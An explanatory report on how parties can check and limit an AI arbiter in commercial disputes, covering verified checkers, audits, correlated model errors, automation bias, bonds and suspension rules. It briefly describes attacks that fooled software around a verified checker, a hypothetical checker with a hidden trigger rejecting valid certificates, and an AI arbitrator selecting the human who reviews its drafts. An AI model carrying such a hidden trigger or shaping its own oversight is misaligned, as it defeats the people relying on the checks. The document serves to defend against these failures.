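Suppose the contract excuses a late delivery if road closures left no route by which the lorry could have arrived before noon. The arbiter can justify rejecting the excuse by naming one such route, which anyone with a map and a list of closures can check, but to justify accepting it, the arbiter has to show that every route was too slow.

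| Ruling | What the arbiter can supply | What the checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The lorry arrived late | The entry in the gate log | Compare two times |
| The delivery was 12 boxes short | The signed count and the order | Subtract one number from the other |
| The lorry could have arrived in time by another route | The route | Check the route against the map and the closures |
| No route would have been fast enough | A proof that excludes every route | Follow every step, of which there may be very many |
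| The supplier packed the goods with reasonable care | Written reasons | Make the same judgement again |

Checking that a solution is valid is often easy, but Glesner argues that efficient checkers for whether it is the best possible are unlikely to exist. A finding that the supplier kept every rule is also harder to check than a finding that it broke one, because a single late arrival proves a breach, while proving compliance requires evidence on every rule in dispute.

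### Verified checkers for untrusted solvers

A solver is a program that searches for a way to satisfy a set of conditions and reports either a solution or that none exists. Security analysts rely on solvers to show, for example, that no attack on a system is possible. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) presents a system that accepts a solver's report that no solution exists only if it comes with a certificate that a checker approves. AI agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the checkers and the mathematical proofs that the checkers accept only correct certificates. A human reviewed the specifications, which state precisely what each checker has to establish, but no human reviewed the checkers' code or the proofs.

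The system certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 programs. Philipp cautions that this doesn't predict how well it would handle other people's code, because the 20 programs were tutorial examples, probes that an agent had written, and the checkers themselves. The faults it helped to find in existing tools are more persuasive. The widely used solver clasp, in its default configuration, reported that a problem had no solution when it had two. Three existing proof checkers accepted "proofs" of false claims. Philipp reported the new defects to the tools' maintainers in November 2026, and clasp's maintainers fixed theirs within three days.

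When Philipp then attacked the system, the verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary code and procedures around them failed in six places. In one attack, an altered program printed "VERIFIED" for a proof that the checker had rejected, because no proof covered the instruction that printed the verdict. The delivery contract has a similar weak point between the ruling and the payment, where even a perfect checker gives no protection if someone can alter its answer before it reaches the escrow agent.

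One solver ignored some of the commands in its input, so it produced a valid proof for the wrong set of conditions. An arbiter could similarly supply a valid certificate for last month's delivery instead of the one in dispute, so the checker should read the case file directly.

Philipp concludes that the specifications are the remaining risk. Software can stop an agent from changing a specification after review, but no tool can establish that it matches what people meant. Suppose the contract requires goods to reach the loading bay by noon, but the specification was written to check when they reach the gate. If a lorry passes the gate at 11.55 and reaches the bay at 12.10, even a checker proven to work correctly will always approve a finding of no breach.

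A specification can also leave too much out. One of Philipp's specifications defined what must be true when the checker accepts a certificate, but did not require the checker to accept every valid certificate. A checker with a hidden trigger for rejecting valid certificates would have met that specification. The buyer and the supplier should therefore read the specification themselves and test it on awkward cases. The operator has little reason to keep it secret, since it should contain only the contract's rules, written more precisely.

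### Records that the software cannot alter

All these checks assume the gate log is accurate. If the arbiter's software keeps the log, an error in that software can change both the ruling and the evidence for it. The parties therefore need an independent record of the facts, one that the arbiter's software cannot have altered.

Election officials had this problem with touchscreen voting machines, many of which stored votes only electronically. To avoid it, Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed that voting systems be software-independent, meaning that a bug or alteration in the software, even an unnoticed one, cannot change who wins without leaving detectable evidence. The software does not have to be free of errors. US federal guidelines for voting systems adopted the principle in 2021.

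Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system" and offers a test for software independence. A system fails if someone able to secretly replace any of its software could then change the result without fear of detection. A touchscreen machine without paper fails, while a scanner that counts paper ballots passes because people can count the same ballots by hand.

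Some errors can be detected but not corrected. Rivest and Wack call a voting system strongly software-independent if officials can both detect a wrong outcome and correct it without running the election again, and weakly software-independent if they can only detect it. In one example they mention, officials expected a machine to hold 10,000 votes, but it had room for only 3,000. The mistake was discovered, but 4,400 votes were lost and part of the election had to be run again.

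The same distinction applies to deliveries. Suppose a camera at the gate counts lorries but does not record their number plates. It counts 41 before the noon deadline, while the arbiter has ruled that only 38 deliveries arrived in time. The parties know that the counts differ by three, but not which suppliers to pay. If the driver and the gatekeeper had signed a timed paper receipt for each delivery, and each company had kept a copy, the parties could correct the three rulings. They would also need a way to get the money back, which the escrow agent could provide by delaying payments.

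Rivest counts a system as software-independent if its records make an audit possible, even if nobody carries one out, though he recommends always auditing. Signed receipts give the buyer and the supplier little protection if nobody compares them with the rulings.

### The Post Office Horizon case

The Horizon scandal shows what can happen to people who have no independent record. Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office, which began installing it in 1999. When a branch's cash fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office held the self-employed subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible for the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases involving Horizon data.

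In 2019 the High Court ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in which the prosecution had depended on Horizon's figures, with no independent evidence that any money was missing. It upheld three others because it found that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those cases.

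English law had made the figures harder to challenge. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A subpostmaster could hardly produce such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs and the detailed transaction data.

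An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in May 2024, and Scotland passed its own Act. The Ministry of Justice did not open a call for evidence on changing the presumption itself until January 2025.

The buyer and the supplier can put the opposite rule in their contract without waiting for reform. If the only evidence for a ruling is a record that the operator's own software produced, the ruling should not release any money until a person has looked at the case. The operator should also have to give either party the logs for its own disputes on request. The losing party would then not have to find a fault in a system it cannot see.

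### How a risk-limiting audit works

Independent records are useful only if somebody compares them with the rulings, and checking all of them by hand would be expensive. Election officials can check a small sample using a risk-limiting audit, which either confirms the reported winner or leads to a full hand count. *Auditing Elections* defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome. A 10% risk limit means that if the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting the result, not that there is a 10% chance that the reported winner is wrong.

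The audit proceeds as follows:

1. Officials store the paper ballots securely and list how many are in each box.
2. They publish the reported result and the risk limit.
3. They use a public source of randomness, such as dice, to choose ballots from the list. Nobody could have known earlier which ballots they would choose.
4. People read the chosen ballots and calculate how strongly these support the reported result.
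5. If the support is strong enough, the audit ends. If not, the officials draw more ballots and repeat the calculation. If they end up counting every ballot, the hand count replaces the reported result.

Suppose that 64,000 people vote, the machines report 54% for Adams and 46% for Baker, and the risk limit is 10%. In one version of the fourth step, the officials start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 0.54/0.5 = 1.08 for every ballot for Adams and by 0.46/0.5 = 0.92 for every ballot for Baker, and stop when it reaches 10.

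If the election was really a tie, each ballot multiplies the score on average by

0.5 × 1.08 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem in probability says that such a score has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10, however many ballots the officials draw. If Baker really won, the chance is lower still. But if the reported result is right, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

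0.54 × ln 1.08 + 0.46 × ln 0.92 ≈ 0.0032

per ballot. It has to reach ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which takes about 2.30/0.0032 ≈ 720 ballots. This is only an average. *rlacalc*, an online calculator for these audits, warns that the number can vary by a factor of ten or more, depending on which ballots the officials happen to draw.

The sample can be much smaller if the machines also publish their reading of each ballot. Changing one ballot from Baker to Adams moves the margin by two votes, so the machines must have misread at least 4% of the ballots to create a false eight-point lead. The chance that 57 random ballots would all match the machines' readings is then at most 0.96⁵⁷, or just under 10%. If the officials find no mismatch in those 57 ballots, they can stop. In practice they plan for a few more, because people mark ballots unclearly and auditors make mistakes.

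Comparing individual ballots in this way can greatly reduce the number that officials must check in real elections. Stark (2023) estimated that auditing a presidential election in California at a 5% risk limit would take about 70 ballots if officials could compare them individually and the reported results were accurate. Comparing whole batches would take about 26,700. Georgia's audit in 2022 tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, but Stark's method would have required only about 1,300.

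The guarantee also depends on an accurate list of ballots. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) points out that errors in the listed batch sizes can invalidate the audit if they are proportionally about as large as the margin. The buyer and the supplier should therefore not let the operator write the list of rulings, since the operator could omit rulings it doesn't want checked. The escrow agent can write the list from its payments.

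### What a sample of rulings leaves uncorrected

The parties could audit the arbiter in almost the same way. Each year they could draw 300 rulings at random from the escrow agent's list and ask the panel of arbitrators to decide those cases again from the signed receipts. If all 300 rulings are right, the arbiter's error rate is below about 1%, by the bound for a clean test result. The arbiter could still make 100 wrong rulings a year that the audit hasn't identified.

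An election audit does not have this problem, because an election has only one outcome. If machines misread 1% of the ballots at random, the errors largely cancel and Adams still wins, so nobody has to find the misread ballots. A wrong ruling takes £5,000 from one company, and an opposite mistake in another case does not make up for that loss, particularly if the operator serves many buyers and suppliers.

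Suppose instead that the panel finds six wrong rulings among the 300. The parties can reverse those payments and estimate that about 200 of the year's rulings were wrong. To correct the other 194 or so, they would have to review the remaining 9,700 files. At an error rate of 2%, reviewing a file recovers 2% × £5,000 = £100 on average, so a full review is worthwhile only if it costs less than that per file. The contract should state in advance how many errors trigger a full review, since the party that gained from the mistakes will otherwise object to paying.

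The election method does suit contract terms that depend on a total. Suppose the buyer may end the contract if more than 5% of the year's 100,000 deliveries are late, and the arbiter reports that 8% were. If the true figure is 5% or less, the arbiter must have wrongly marked at least 3% of all deliveries as late. The parties can check this by comparing its rulings on randomly chosen deliveries with the signed receipts. If the arbiter did make that many errors, the chance that 76 rulings in a row would match the receipts is at most 0.97⁷⁶, or just under 10%. A larger sample would be sensible before ending a contract, but it would still be far smaller than 100,000.

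### Second opinions from other AI systems

Having people review every file is too expensive, so the parties may want other AI systems to do it, at about £40,000 a year for each extra arbiter.

Suppose that three arbiters each get 5% of cases wrong, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err on the same case, which has a probability of

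3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

This would be a great improvement, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence:

| How the errors fall | Majority wrong | Wrong rulings in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.7% | About 70 |
| All three err together on 2% of cases, and independently on the rest | 2.3% | About 230 |
| All three err on the same cases | 5% | 500 |
| Exactly two err in every case where any does | 7.5% | 750 |

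The last row is unlikely in practice, but it shows that a vote can even be worse than a single arbiter.

Measurements suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Newer models have since replaced most of those studied, but this finding gives no reason to expect better models to be more independent reviewers.

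The 60% figure cannot be put directly into the calculation above. When the only possible rulings are breach and no breach, two arbiters that are both wrong always agree. The parties need to know how often the arbiters are wrong about the same case, and they can measure this with the cases they have already prepared. Suppose two arbiters each make 100 errors on the same 2,000 cases. If the errors were independent, about five cases would appear on both lists. If 40 do, the correlation between their errors is

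(0.02 − 0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.37,

where 0.02 is the share of cases that both got wrong. A correlation of zero would mean that their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and a correlation of one that they always err together.

Using different suppliers does not guarantee a low figure. Rivest doubted that running several voting systems from different manufacturers side by side would remove the dependence on software. Philipp's agents reviewed one another's work without seeing each other's output, but nearly all of them ran on the same model, and he acknowledges that this separation does not make their errors independent. He recommends using a second model family for one member of each pair. Another reason to do so is that models judging other models' answers favour those from their own family, according to research cited in *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

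Huang and colleagues propose a more varied panel. Their system breaks a model's reasoning into parts, and ordinary programs, language models and human experts vote on them. It reached 72.4% accuracy in their tests, 4% to 18% above the methods they compared it with. That is too low for deciding disputes, but the division of labour is sensible. A program can compare an arrival time with noon, a language model can look for a receipt the arbiter overlooked, and a person can decide whether the packing was reasonable.

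A reviewer should look at the reasons as well as the result. For example, two models might calculate a patient's stroke risk and both reach the correct score of 2, even though one of them confused the patient's age with other numbers and skipped a rule, and its mistakes cancelled out. An audit of results alone would pass both models, but the one that made mistakes would probably fail on a slightly different patient.

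A second opinion is more useful for finding doubtful rulings than for outvoting the arbiter. Suppose people decide every case on which the three arbiters disagree. If the arbiters' errors are independent, people will decide about 1,400 of the 10,000 cases, and about one wrong ruling will remain. If all three arbiters make the same error on 2% of cases, people will decide about 870, but the 200 shared errors will remain because the arbiters agree on them. The panel should therefore draw the 300 files for its random audit from the cases on which all the arbiters agreed, because people already decide the rest.

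## Deciding how much enforcement to hand over

An audit that finds a wrong ruling helps only if somebody can still get the money back. The harm from an arbiter's errors therefore depends partly on what effect the contract gives each ruling. The parties can treat a ruling as advice, or they can have it trigger a £5,000 transfer within a second.

### Four grades of delegation

The table sets out four arrangements. The evidence in each row comes on top of the evidence in the rows above it.

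| Grade | What the arbiter's answer does | How the parties undo an error | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing, unless the parties act on it | They ignore it | A test on a sample of their own disputes |
| Draft for a human to sign | Becomes binding once a person approves it | The person corrects it before signing | Proof that the reviewers catch wrong drafts |
| Ruling with a challenge period | Takes effect unless a party objects in time | The loser objects, and the money stays in escrow | Separate rates for false and missed breaches, planted cases, a check on which version is running, and proof that notices reach the loser |
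| Immediate execution | Moves the money at once | Somebody recovers the payment afterwards | Independent records of the facts, a bond, and a party able to repay |

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that has run private dispute resolution since 1926, sells a tool of the first kind. Its Resolution Simulator, announced in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026), gives one party a simulated, non-binding decision in a dispute that can be settled on documents. The decision is based only on that party's submissions, so a company that leaves out its opponent's best evidence will get an overly favorable decision.

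The grades are not strictly ordered by risk. A signed award can be much harder to reverse than an automatic ruling that waits a week for objections, so signing an award carelessly may do more damage than letting a ruling take effect without a signature.

The buyer and the supplier can choose different grades for different kinds of dispute. They might let the arbiter rule on late deliveries, subject to challenge, because a gate log can settle those. They might ask it only for a draft when the question is whether the supplier packed with reasonable care. Disputes over deliveries worth more than £50,000 could go to a human, whatever the question.

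### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's main AI product drafts awards for a human to sign. It opened in November 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no hearing, according to the Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The Association trained it on its own past awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) puts the training set at more than 1,500 awards, while Law360 (2025) gives about 1,400 cases.

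The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, lay down the procedure:

1. Both parties agree to use the system. If the respondent refuses but an earlier contract requires arbitration with the Association, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The claimant pays $2,500, which covers the human arbitrator as well as the administration.
2. The parties file their arguments and evidence in turn, with ten business days for each submission.
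3. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties comment on the summaries.
4. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the Association's roster. A party can object, for instance on grounds of bias, and the AI then selects another.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and must normally issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

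The parties can usefully check the AI's summaries because they know their own documents best and will notice if it has misread an invoice. But this check covers only whether the AI understood their submissions. According to *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's web page for the product, the parties see neither the analysis of the key issues nor the draft award. If the AI summarises both sides perfectly and then misapplies a clause, only the human arbitrator can notice.

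Once the award is signed, little can be done about a mistake. The parties have ten business days to ask for corrections, and the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. Courts seldom help. David Horton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), explains that federal law lets courts set aside an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or showed bias, but that courts generally cannot examine the reasoning. He doubts that an invented citation would be enough on its own. The rules also exempt the Association and the arbitrator from liability. Protection against a bad draft therefore depends almost entirely on one person's review before signing, unless the parties agreed at the start that the award would only be advisory.

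Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) objects that a first draft tends to shape the final text, and that the AI selects the arbitrator on unpublished criteria. The system therefore chooses the person who will check its work. Nobody has shown that it prefers lenient reviewers, but the parties cannot rule this out. Drawing at random from the qualified arbitrators would remove the doubt without any drawback.

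### What the Association claims and what others know

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) claims that its AI arbitrator resolves cases 20% to 25% faster and cuts costs by 35% to 45%. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025) attributed similar figures to "early testing", so they cannot have come from live cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both parties must consent to its use.

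The figures for speed are also hard to reconcile. The Association told Bloomberg Government that the time for a case could fall from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, a cut of 40% to 50%, which is about twice the headline claim. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, even a case without a counterclaim takes at least 45 business days, or about nine weeks, from filing to award. The shorter times are possible only if the parties file early or the Association starts counting some time after the case is filed.

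There is almost no independent evidence on the quality of the awards. The law firm Akin Gump promised to brief its clients again once more reliable data exist. Travers Smith, another law firm, wants to know how often the human arbitrators confirm or overturn the AI's decisions. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* pointed out that the Association had published no firm guidance on how closely the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft.

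By late 2026 the Association had nevertheless extended the product to commercial disputes that need no hearing. In August a Canadian company, ADR Chambers (2026), launched a similar service for small claims, in which the AI reaches a decision and a human reviews the award before its release.

For now, both services keep a human at the end of the process, and they have good legal reason to. Amy Schmitz, another law professor interviewed by Bloomberg Government, doubts that American courts would enforce an award that no human had signed off on. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* (Bolado, 2026) reports that the International Chamber of Commerce is preparing a protocol that also leaves the decision with the arbitrator. No court has yet settled how much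 help arbitrators may take from AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a losing party alleged that his arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case, but a federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction.

### Whether reviewers correct a machine's draft

Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that arbitrators may end up approving software's output instead of deciding cases. There seems to be no published experiment on arbitrators who review AI awards, so the closest evidence is indirect.

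In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it missed the event 41% of the time. Students without an aid missed only 3% of the same events, though both groups had the same instruments.

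Professionals also follow wrong automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists about scans they would probably have read correctly alone.

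Reading a scan is quick work, and an arbitrator with a file and several days may do better. Deference also isn't the only way for a human check to fail. Suppose that the arbiter drafts a wrong ruling in a fraction *e* of cases, that the reviewer catches a fraction *c* of the wrong drafts, and that the reviewer spoils a fraction *s* of the right ones. The share of wrong rulings that go out is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*.

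If *e* is 2%, *c* is 50% and *s* is 1%, this comes to 1% + 0.98%, or 1.98%. The reviewer corrects half of the arbiter's errors but introduces almost as many new ones.

The parties can learn little about any of this from the approval rate. If the arbiter errs in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of drafts, and a reviewer who never opened the file would approve 100%. They can learn far more by slipping drafts with known errors into the reviewer's pile. If the reviewer signs 30 out of 50 wrong drafts and catches the other 20, *c* is about 40%, and the parties should not rely much on the signature.

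The parties can also require a reviewer to write down a provisional ruling before seeing the arbiter's draft, so that the reviewer has something to compare it with. This uses up most of the time the draft was meant to save, so the parties might require it only for disputes over large sums and a random tenth of other cases. A reviewer who agrees with the arbiter noticeably more often when shown the draft first is probably deferring to it.

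### Baseball's challenge system

In Major League Baseball, a human umpire still calls each ball or strike, but since the 2026 season the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to appeal the call to a camera system that tracks the pitch. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge if it succeeds. The player has to decide at once, without help from the bench.

The league tried the system during spring training in 2025. Players made 1,182 challenges, about four a game, and 52.2% of them overturned the umpire's call. Catchers succeeded 56% of the time, batters 50% and pitchers 41%. A challenge took about 14 seconds on average.

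Umpires get about 94% of calls right, according to UmpScorecards, a website that grades them, even though 52% of challenged calls are overturned. The overturn rate is high because players challenge the calls that look wrong, and the limit of two failed challenges makes them selective. Most errors probably stand. A game has roughly 150 pitches at which the batter doesn't swing, so an umpire with 94% accuracy makes about nine mistakes, and four challenges, half of them successful, correct two of those.

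To estimate the arbiter's error rate, the buyer and the supplier need a random sample of its decisions, because the results of appeals can mislead them. Half of the appeals could succeed even if most of the arbiter's decisions are right, and none might succeed because appealing is too expensive.

In baseball, the machine's call can be final because the league defines the strike zone by measurements. The zone is as wide as the plate and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Cameras can measure that better than an umpire can. A delivery contract could likewise let a calibrated gate camera overrule a depot manager about an arrival time, but reasonable care can't be measured this way.

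### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. For almost two years, the system could accuse a claimant, find them guilty and start collecting the money without anyone at the agency looking at the case.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. Some discrepancies came from its own arithmetic, because employers reported wages by the quarter and the system could spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost his job would appear to have earned $500 in every week, including the eight in which he had truthfully reported no wages.

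The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, which included a question about whether they had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits. The questionnaire often went to an online account that the person had stopped using when the benefits ended. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS found fraud. The penalty could be four times the benefits, on top of repayment and interest, so someone who had received $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people first learned of the accusation that way.

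The agency re-examined 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and reversed 93% of them. A larger review in 2017 covered 40,195 such findings and reversed 85%. It also covered 22,589 findings in which agency staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. Staff involvement roughly halved the error rate, if the two groups were otherwise alike, but the process was still too unreliable to justify punishing people.

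The state refunded about $21 million. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process. That October, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle the case.

MiDAS formally had a challenge period, since claimants could answer the questionnaire and later appeal. But the agency took silence as proof of guilt without making sure the claimant had received the questionnaire. As in the Horizon cases, the accused also had to contest figures from a system they couldn't examine.

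The buyer and the supplier can avoid this with a few contract clauses. The challenge period should start only when a named person at the losing company acknowledges the ruling, and if that person never acknowledges it, the ruling should go to a human. The notice should identify the evidence that decided the case. An automatic ruling should release only the sum in escrow and never impose a penalty, so the most an error can cost is the payment for one delivery.

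### How long to wait and who pays for a challenge

The supplier already has a month to appeal a finding of breach before it takes effect. The buyer could ask for a waiting period after findings of no breach too, since wrongly released payments would cost it about £75,000 a year at the agreed ceiling.

Waiting also costs money, because about 7,000 payments rightly due to the supplier would arrive late. At 6% interest, a month's delay costs about £25 on each £5,000, or roughly £173,000 a year, which is more than twice what the buyer could save. A week's delay costs about £40,000 a year, so it is worthwhile if the buyer can spot and challenge more than about half of the wrong releases within the week. The companies can reduce the cost further by keeping the escrow money in an account that pays interest to whoever wins.

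Someone also has to pay the human who hears the challenge. If a hearing costs £300 and the challenger always pays, a company has to spend £300 to correct somebody else's mistake. If challenges are free, every loser might file one, and the humans would again be deciding 10,000 cases a year. It is better if the challenger pays when the ruling is upheld and the operator pays when it is overturned. This also gives the operator a reason to reduce errors.

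Under that rule, a company with a chance *w* of winning £5,000 will gain on average by challenging when

*w* × £5,000 > (1 − *w*) × £300,

or when *w* exceeds about 6%. Only hopeless challenges drop out. But for a delivery worth £200, the same fee discourages anyone with less than a 60% chance of winning, so an arbiter could be careless about small deliveries and hear few complaints. The fee should therefore be a percentage of the amount in dispute. Baseball's method, which takes away the right to challenge after a set number of failures, is another way to discourage weak challenges and doesn't favour the richer side.

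### The bond that deters a false ruling

Fees and audits deal with honest mistakes, while the bond is meant to deter bribery. The size of the bond depends on what the operator could gain and how likely it is to be caught.

Let *G* be the operator's gain from one false ruling and *p* the probability of detection. If nobody detects the ruling, the operator keeps *G*. If somebody does, suppose that it loses the gain and also forfeits the bond *B*. Its expected profit is

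(1 − *p*)*G* − *pB*,

which is zero or less when

*B* ≥ *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

A supplier would pay at most £5,000 to win a £5,000 dispute. If *G* is £5,000 and *p* is 10%, the bond must be at least £5,000 × 0.9/0.1 = £45,000.

Now suppose that the operator sells *n* such rulings, that each has an independent 10% chance of detection, and that a single discovery is enough to forfeit the bond and all the gains. The chance that it escapes entirely is 0.9ⁿ. For twenty rulings, this is about 12%, and the necessary bond is

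£100,000 × 0.122/0.878 ≈ £13,800.

Each further ruling the operator sells adds £5,000 to its possible profit but puts the profits from earlier ones at risk. Deterring a single false ruling takes the largest bond, because an operator that sells only one has a 90% chance of going undetected and no earlier profits to lose. The parties cannot know in advance how many rulings the operator might sell, so they have to set the bond at that largest amount, £45,000.

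This reasoning depends on taking back the gains. Reversing the payments recovers the money from the supplier, but it doesn't recover a bribe that the operator has already spent. If the operator keeps its gains in every case, the condition becomes *B* ≥ *nG*/(1 − 0.9ⁿ), and the result changes direction:

| False rulings sold | Chance that nobody detects any | Bond needed if the operator loses all gains on discovery | Bond needed if it keeps them |
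|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | £45,000 | £50,000 |
| 5 | 59% | £36,000 | £61,000 |
| 10 | 35% | £26,800 | £76,800 |
| 20 | 12% | £13,800 | £113,800 |

If bribes can't be recovered, a £45,000 bond would not deter anything in the table. The contract should therefore either make the operator repay any bribe as a debt, guaranteed by a parent company or insurer, or require a bond large enough to cover the bribes the operator could plausibly take in a year.

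Raising *p* is usually cheaper than raising *B*. A random audit of 300 rulings in 10,000 has only a 3% chance of detecting any one false ruling, so deterring it would take a bond of about £162,000. If the losing party can demand a proof or a recomputation, and would expose a false ruling 80% of the time, a bond of £1,250 is enough. A bond *B* deters a single false ruling only if *p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *B*), so for a delivery with £50,000 at stake and a £45,000 bond, the parties need at least a 53% chance of detection.

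The parties must also limit what forfeits the bond. At the agreed ceilings, an honest arbiter makes about 155 errors a year, and a random audit of 3% of its rulings has about a 99% chance of finding at least one. If any error forfeited the bond, no honest operator would post £45,000. An ordinary error should lead only to reversal of the payment and the cost of the hearing. The whole bond should be at risk when the committed arbiter cannot reproduce a ruling or when there is proof of a bribe.

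Whoever exposed the ruling should not receive all of the forfeited bond either. An operator that expected exposure could ask a friend at one of the companies to report it first and share the money. If half the bond goes to a charity or to the panel's running costs, the operator still loses at least £22,500.

### Three proposals

Some organisations want to use automated rulings much more widely. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has sketched automated arbitration as one of several AI tools that could help people cooperate. If a ruling cost almost nothing, people could make and enforce agreements that are too small or too fast-moving for a court. But someone would still have to persuade both sides, before any dispute, that the system was neutral and hard to manipulate. The first months of the Association's system suggest that this may be the hardest part.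 Although the Association is a century old and a human signed the system's rulings, it struggled to find two parties who would both agree to use the system.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for delegating work of any kind to AI agents. It matches the controls on a task to features such as how easily someone can verify the result and reverse the effects, much as the four grades do. It also recommends dividing a task until somebody can check the outcome of each part, which would suit a dispute about a short delivery better than one about reasonable care. The paper warns against placing people in a chain of delegation to absorb the blame when they have no real control over the outcome. A reviewer with many drafts and little time could end up in that position. The paper does not report a trial of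 the framework.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding some of the missing research and tools through its £50 million Scaling Trust programme, which aims to let AI agents negotiate, coordinate and verify one another's claims on behalf of people who have no reason to trust each other. The programme includes an arena where teams can attack one another's systems. Such tests would be especially useful for arbiters, since the parties in a dispute can gain money by fooling them. The programme is at an early stage and doesn't yet provide evidence about any arbiter the buyer and supplier could hire.

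### When to suspend the arbiter

A contract that delegates enforcement should also specify when the delegation stops. If the parties leave this until something goes wrong, the company that is winning will see no problem. They could agree that automatic payments stop as soon as any of the following happens:

- The running version's fingerprint is missing or is not on the approved list.
- The committed arbiter cannot reproduce a ruling that it supposedly made.
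- The arbiter misses a third planted breach within a year.
- Successful challenges jump. If three a week is normal, ten in one week would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time.
- The bond falls below the agreed amount, or its guarantor withdraws.
- The gate log or another independent record fails. In this case, only the disputes that depend on the record need to stop.

Either company should be able to trigger a suspension by itself, because the evidence may be in its own files. To prevent abuse, the suspension should lapse after three working days unless the panel of arbitrators confirms it. A company that triggered one without good grounds should also pay the interest on the delayed payments.

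If the arbiter is suspended because of a fault in its accuracy, it can go back to writing drafts while people make the decisions. If the parties no longer know which program is running, even the drafts are suspect, and people should work from the original documents. The 10,000 disputes a year amount to about 40 every working day. At half an hour each, that is 20 hours of work a day, or three arbitrators sitting separately full time. The companies need to book that capacity in advance, because otherwise they will be under pressure from unpaid invoices to restart the arbiter too early.

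Before the arbiter restarts, the operator should explain the fault and the corrected version should pass the secret test. The panel should also find the last date with good evidence that the arbiter was working properly, and review the rulings made since then. If that date was 20 days before the suspension, about 550 rulings need review, and the escrow agent should keep any money from those cases that it still holds.

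## Agreements between states that do not trust each other's equipment

The buyer and the supplier can go to court if the operator breaks the contract, and they can probably find a chip maker that neither of them suspects. Rival states often have neither option. When one state inspects another's nuclear weapons, the inspected state fears that the measuring equipment will record its secrets, while the inspecting state fears that it will report a pass regardless of what it measures. Each therefore wants to supply the equipment and has good reason to refuse the other's. They may also have no court to go to, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction.

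Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for more than thirty years, and researchers who want to verify agreements on AI now borrow from their work.

### Information barriers

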